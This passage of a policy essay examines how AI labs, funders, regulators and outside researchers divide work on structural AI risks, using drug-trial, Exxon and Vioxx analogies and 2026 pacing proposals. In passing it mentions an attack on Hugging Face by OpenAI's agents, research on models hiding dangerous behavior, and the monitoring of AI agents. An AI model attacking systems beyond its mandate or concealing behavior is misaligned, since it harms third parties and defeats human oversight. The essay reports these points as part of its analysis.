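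Drug research allows a more precise estimate. In a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion overall. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

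The sponsored studies were about as good as the others by the usual standards, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy methods did not explain the gap. A company can conduct a trial properly and still favor its drug, for example by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug, or by not publishing a disappointing result. Similarly, even if every study an AI lab publishes is careful, the published studies together can mislead.

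Measuring how much companies leave unpublished requires a complete list of the studies they ran. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for drugs, because companies must submit their trials to get a drug approved. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what medical journals published, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*.

| The FDA's judgment of the result | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
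|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when only 51% were. Nobody can make this comparison for the labs' research on society. It would be possible if labs announced each study in a public register before seeing the results, and they could set one up without waiting for a law.

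These percentages don't apply to AI. Nearly every drug trial tests whether a treatment works, so its results can be compared with those of independent trials of similar drugs. But no university can rerun Anthropic's study of disempowerment in a million and a half conversations with Claude. The direction of any bias is also less certain, because a drug company nearly always gains from a good result, while a lab can gain from an alarming one that makes its product look powerful.

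### What Exxon knew

Carson's comparison with Exxon is worth examining because the oil company's own scientists did good work on a harm that no single company caused. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts those scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as government and university forecasts.

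The company's scientists published some of this in academic journals, but few voters or legislators read those journals. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of the company's internal documents acknowledged that people were warming the planet, compared with 12% of its paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, 81% of which expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

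A right to publish is not enough to make a lab open if the company tells the public something else. A lab could let its economists post a careful paper on falling wages while its lobbyists assured a legislature there was nothing to worry about. Judging a lab's openness therefore requires comparing its papers with what it tells lawmakers and customers.

Exxon is a poor model for AI labs in two respects. Exxon was forecasting a physical process that scientists understood fairly well, whereas no lab has a tested theory of how AI will affect wages or democracy, so labs are less likely to be hiding a correct forecast. But governments could measure temperatures without Exxon's help, and other scientists reached the same result despite its silence. For some effects of AI, only the labs have detailed records, so outsiders would find it harder to discover what the labs didn't publish. Some AI executives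 have also been more vocal about the risks than their critics, as when Dario Amodei warned of mass unemployment.

### Who watches a drug after approval

Medicine also has a case where society stopped relying on a company's willingness to publish. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are common, so a doctor who saw one could not tell whether Vioxx had caused it. The increase became visible only across thousands of patients.

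In 2000, a Merck-funded trial showed more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning on its own, and it and Merck did not agree on one until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another of its trials confirmed the danger. David Graham of the FDA and several co-authors studied the risk in the records of 1.4 million members of a health insurance plan. In *The Lancet* in 2005, they estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

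Before 2007, drug companies already had to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days. That year Congress gave the agency the power to require new studies and safety warnings for drugs already on sale, and told it to set up a system that could search the health records of 100 million patients by 2012. The FDA can therefore learn about a problem from records that manufacturers don't control, and act without their agreement. Drug companies still do much of the research, but the public's protection depends less on whether they publish it.

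Moving the work to a public agency did not remove the pressure on researchers. Graham told the Senate that superiors at the FDA had pushed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. The agency disputed his account. A government that depends on AI companies for growth or military strength might not welcome bad news from its own staff either. It helped Graham that the records belonged to a third organization and that a journal published the results.

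The system works quite well for some harms from chatbots. If one company's chatbot made users more likely to lose touch with reality, an agency could compare its users with other people and order a change. The system works much less well for gradual disempowerment. When a drug causes heart attacks, each one is a definite event in a medical record, and patients who never took the drug provide a comparison. But there is no record of the moment when a profession loses its bargaining power, and once most employers use AI, there may be hardly any left without it to serve as a comparison.

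Drug regulators face a similar limit with antibiotics. A prescription can cure the patient and still help bacteria develop resistance, which makes the drug less useful for everyone else. Reports of side effects would not show this, because the patient has not been harmed. American health and agriculture agencies have therefore tested bacteria from sick people, farm animals and meat sold in shops for resistance since 1996, whichever company made the drug. The equivalent for AI would be to regularly measure wages, hiring and public opinion across the whole population, and to combine the results with usage data from every major lab.

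## Whether outside institutions have taken up the work

An institution that took over work on structural risks from AI labs would need staff, money, data and the authority to act on what it found. Health agencies, for example, can track resistant bacteria across a whole country because they have laboratories, access to samples and government backing.

The people AI harms can rarely do this work themselves. MIT Sloan describes a study in which experts assessed AI risks for 2025 to 2030. They considered the information and finance sectors especially vulnerable, but thought those most vulnerable to a risk are often not the best placed to address it. A newspaper that loses readers to chatbots, for instance, has no say in how chatbots work.

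### Staff and money

80,000 Hours roughly estimates that far fewer people work on many other risks than on alignment and control, so the labs' potential partners are probably small. Some of the main work on gradual disempowerment comes from a few academics, including Kulveit, who leads a research group at Charles University in Prague, and Duvenaud, who teaches at the University of Toronto.

A few programs have money for work on structural risks. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, through what is now its AI Security Institute. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project, enough to employ perhaps two researchers for a year. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million.

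Together these two programs come to about $26 million over several years. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group but dropped the plan. The comparison is rough, since Brockman is not the company and other funders also support work on structural risks, but it suggests that a relatively small amount of money would make a difference.

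A direct comparison with the labs' own spending is impossible, because they don't publish how much they spend on each kind of safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Their example is an invented company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable and 4% for all other research. Real disclosures would show how much a lab puts into safety, but they would have to break down the other research further to show how much of it concerns structural risks.

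Some outside money goes to work that the labs also do, rather than to what they leave undone. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do realistic tasks. In 2025 it planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas, including experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behavior.

### Which research experts would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which technical work on AI safety and security deserves more money. They divided the field into 105 areas, and respondents rated those they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly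 they agreed that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score of up to 25.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help build weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
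| 4 | Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.4 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 |
| 11 | Safety and unexpected behavior when agents interact | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.6 |

Every multi-agent area in the survey ranked in the top 30, but Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on multi-agent safety among the labs' publications. If the respondents are right, a modest sum would achieve something in this field, and lack of money explains its slow progress better than lack of ideas.

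But the ranking is based on very few people's ratings. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and 53 responded, but only six or seven rated each of the three multi-agent areas in the table. Multi-agent testing would have dropped from seventh place to about fourteenth if one person had rated its tractability two points lower. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, so people who work on multi-agent safety probably supplied many of its ratings. The finding that all the multi-agent areas did fairly well is more reliable than the exact rank of any one of them.

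The survey also left out governance and research on how AI and society affect each other, so it can't show whether experts would rather spend $10 million on groups of agents or on workers' bargaining power. About 84% of respondents who described their background worked mainly in computer science or machine learning, and only 7% in public policy.

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for shared facilities where researchers can test groups of agents. IAPS, the think tank that led the survey, also urged the US government to make multi-agent systems one of four goals in its 2025 plan for AI research. Researchers have set out what they would do with more support. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), for example, identifies gaps in research on keeping systems of interacting agents secure, and a revised version came out in April 2026. Such work makes it easier for a funder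 or a new researcher to begin, but the research still needs funding.

### What outsiders cannot see

Money doesn't help much if researchers can't observe what they want to study. According to Strauss and colleagues, AI companies alone have access to four kinds of information:

- records of how users interact with a model and how it responds
- reports of safety incidents
- the data and methods that shaped the model's behavior after its initial training
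- the results of the company's own tests

Without these, academics have to study incidents that reach the press, or the few public collections of conversations. Some work with a company instead, but Strauss and colleagues say such partnerships usually come with tight restrictions and that the company has to approve what the academics publish.

The proposed system would have different levels of access. Academics with confirmed identities would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. For high-risk uses of AI, each company would supply three streams of data. One would record events, with enough random noise added to hide any individual user. Another would trace the steps a system took to reach a result. The third would describe the model, including its version number, training and known limitations.

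The proposal is valuable because it would combine these streams. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations had become more common, but they could not tell whether Claude or its users had changed. A researcher who could see that the increase began the week a new version came out would have good reason to suspect the model. If several companies recorded events in the same format, researchers could also find out whether people who use different chatbots are becoming more alike in their opinions, which no single lab's records can show. Strauss and colleagues say that commercial monitoring tools already use similar formats, so the extra effort for companies would be small.

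Companies have a good reason to refuse, because their records could help someone sue them. Strauss and colleagues therefore want legal protection both for companies that share data and for researchers who probe their systems. They point to American banks, which have to report suspicious transactions to the government. Customers can't sue a bank for making such a report in good faith.

This comparison supports giving access to regulators more than to academics. The reports go to a government agency, and the law forbids banks to reveal that they exist, so a professor could not write a paper about them. The protection also covers only the act of reporting, not any wrongdoing by the bank that the report reveals. An AI company might still fear that its records would prove its chatbot had harmed people, but a law that kept such records out of court would leave victims worse off.

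### What labs have opened since

In a 2025 paper, Strauss and colleagues criticized Anthropic for analyzing app users' conversations but not those of business customers. The company's Economic Index has since covered both, and OpenAI has opened some of its data to selected outside researchers.

The largest change concerns safety inside the labs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

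People with this much access could see most of what Strauss and colleagues list. But their job is to check the lab's safety practices, not to study what AI does to society. A sociologist who wants to know whether chatbots replace friendships still depends on a lab's invitation or on what it chooses to publish.

OpenAI has released information that matters for rules on the pace of AI progress. In late 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well its models predict text, showing that progress has sped up remarkably over the past year or so. He suggested that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level on this measure until people understand and can monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help but other limits would work better, partly because companies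 could game the measure. Pachocki himself had warned that the measure is hard to compare across labs. Outsiders could hardly have had this discussion without these figures, which only OpenAI had.

### Labs ask the government to manage their race

Racing between developers is the structural risk that labs have most openly asked governments to deal with. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

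The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This situation closely matches Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions needed to control the pace of AI development.

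One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. So some people who want the government to take charge still think part of the work belongs to the labs.

Amodei endorsed the idea on September 12, in the essay that announced the outside evaluators. His reasons for slowing down were AI's growing role in building better AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic could let in evaluators by itself, but the other two steps in his plan required AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and their governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

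Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies made such an agreement when their leaders publicly supported a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the July statement as an early sign of coordination. Amodei had foreseen the problem and written that the government would need to mediate talks between labs about a slowdown, or at least make them possible.

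The plaintiffs do not object when a company slows down by itself or when companies ask Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). No court has decided yet whether statements of support made on the same day amount to an agreement. If the plaintiffs are right, labs cannot lawfully agree on a pace among themselves, and only a government can set one for all of them.

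### What one company can do alone

Amodei became more specific on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a law that would require AI companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The law would let the government block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After training a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

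Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The table combines figures from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) with Larsen and Dean's estimate for a limit on computing power.

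| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help improve AI | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
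| From January 2027, at most 15% of computing power for making AI more capable | About a year until AI progress accelerates explosively |

These are median results from a model with a lot of uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent confirmation.

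A six-week postponement gains only a few days, mostly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate therefore shows that this step is weak, but a company acting alone might still be able to do more. If Anthropic stopped all its work on more capable models for a year and its closest competitor were two months behind, the world would have an equally capable model two months later than otherwise. The leading company can delay the most advanced AI only by the length of its lead, unless others slow down too.

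Amodei thinks one company might start what he calls a race to the top by showing that a safety practice is workable, so that others adopt it to keep up. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives a single lab more influence than estimated. His account is plausible because top researchers are scarce. Curi gives no figures on how often these researchers choose an employer for its safety record, but reports that an OpenAI investor said chief executives must embrace safety and regulation to keep them.

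Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to compete for the lead to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei admits the tension. The outcome depends on whether competitors copy Anthropic's caution more than its speed. Practices such as letting in evaluators may spread this way because they barely reduce a company's lead. A long pause would reduce it a great deal, so competitors are least likely to copy the measures that gain the most time.

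The estimates also help in judging Amodei's proposed law. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment. Of the measures in the table, only the limit on computing power comes close to providing that much time, and every major developer would have to obey it. Lifland thinks that safety requires many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and therefore an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

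### Who should write the rules

On the day Amodei published his proposals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI thus no longer treats making each system safe as sufficient, at least for the most capable AI. Altman and Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could exceed only after proving that their safeguards worked.

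David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that a large lab can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over a single family of models, but that a small firm adapting models for many different customers could not afford them.

This is a real danger with rules that large companies propose, but how strong the objection is depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies and frontier models. If the law defined these by cost or ability, a firm that adapts an existing model to read invoices would be exempt. The definition would need care, because some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

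In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown could help the leader keep its position, though a waiting period would also hurt the leader most, because its model would be the best one sitting unused. Sacks wants fewer rules and Karpf wants the companies to have less power, but on both accounts a government should not let a lab's proposal replace its own judgment.

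Deciding whether to block a model takes expertise. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects many decisions to be disputed because the science of measuring AI risks is still so weak. An agency that could stop a training run but had nobody able to assess the evidence would have to rely on the lab it was supposed to restrain.

### Washington hands the task back

The US government has so far left most of the task with the companies. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord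 is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

The accord could make individual labs more careful, but controls inside each company don't remove the pressure to keep up with the others, which the employees had said no company could handle. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Congress has the authority to pass one but has not decided to do so, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes "political intransigence" in Washington.

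Governments have taken on some smaller tasks. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and California has a law on frontier AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global agreement that people must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal. None of these limits the pace of AI development.

Labs are partly responsible for this, because some have worked against binding rules. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill a month after OpenAI opposed it. In 2025 some politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing a federal law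 to replace the state rules. Amodei publicly opposed this, and now wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation and the candidates who supported it. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Sources close to the companies said instead that the companies now see some regulation as inevitable and are trying to make it as favorable to themselves as possible. Both explanations may be true. Officials in Washington complained that AI companies oppose a proposal and later support it, or the reverse, which makes it harder to plan a law around their positions.

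The record is mixed and varies by lab. A company comes close to the shell game that Kulveit describes when it opposes state rules by arguing that the federal government should act, while the federal government does nothing. A company that publishes draft principles and opposes efforts to block state laws has done more to hand the task to outside institutions.

### A planned share or a filled gap

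Outside institutions are clearly doing some of the work. But a university might study groups of agents as its part in a sensible division of labor, or because nobody else would. The papers could look the same either way, so one has to look at how the work began and how AI labs treat it.

| What to observe | Planned share | Filled gap |
|---|---|---|
| How the work began | The lab named someone to do it, and they agreed | Outsiders noticed that nobody was doing it |
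| What the lab contributes | Data, access, money or staff time | Little beyond what is already public |
| What happens to the results | The lab uses them in its decisions | The lab need not respond |
| What happens if the outsiders stop | The lab looks for a replacement or does the work itself | The work ends, and the lab carries on as before |

The work of the evaluators inside Anthropic counts as a planned share by the first two of these signs, because the company invited them, gave them a defined job and let them in. Anthropic's fellowship program also provided resources for outside work on teams of agents. Both arrangements mostly serve safety within labs or among agents, where developers have their own reasons to want results.

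The design of rules for slowing AI looks more like a gap that an outside group filled. The employees had asked the US government for help, but the response a week later came from the AI Futures Project, which published a list of possible rules. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group said it had spent most of a week on the rules and that none was as polished as its earlier work. It hoped to start a discussion and to have more robust proposals in a few months. The response was quick and useful, but a few forecasters working for a week cannot replace a government ministry.

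Even here, the evidence is mixed. The group wrote about delaying the use of new models in AI research, and Amodei later proposed a version of this idea. Anthropic may have taken it from the group, or both may have arrived at it separately. A lab could settle such questions by saying which outside work it used and what it changed as a result.

The British grants and the Cooperative AI Foundation are harder to classify. A government and a philanthropist paid for them, not the labs, although people from two labs sat on the foundation's board. Both might have started even if the labs had been doing plenty of this work themselves, so their existence doesn't show that any lab had arranged for someone else to do it.

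Unplanned work can be as good as planned work. The chemists in Kitcher's example could divide research well without anyone assigning it, and outsiders can fill the gaps labs leave in the same way. But unplanned work is less dependable, because nobody who steps in voluntarily has promised to continue and nobody is responsible for checking what remains undone. If a foundation changed its priorities, a lab that had counted on its work would notice at once, while a lab that had never thought about it might not notice for years.

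For this reason, a lab's reaction when a partner fails is the most revealing of the four signs, though also the one outsiders can observe least often. On racing, labs asked the government to set a common pace, and it declined. Anthropic then adopted its short waiting period and postponed a training run, and several labs repeated their appeals. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the steps Anthropic took in place of government action would gain a few weeks at most. No lab has yet made a comparable public request of a government about lost bargaining power or about a population's opinions growing alike.
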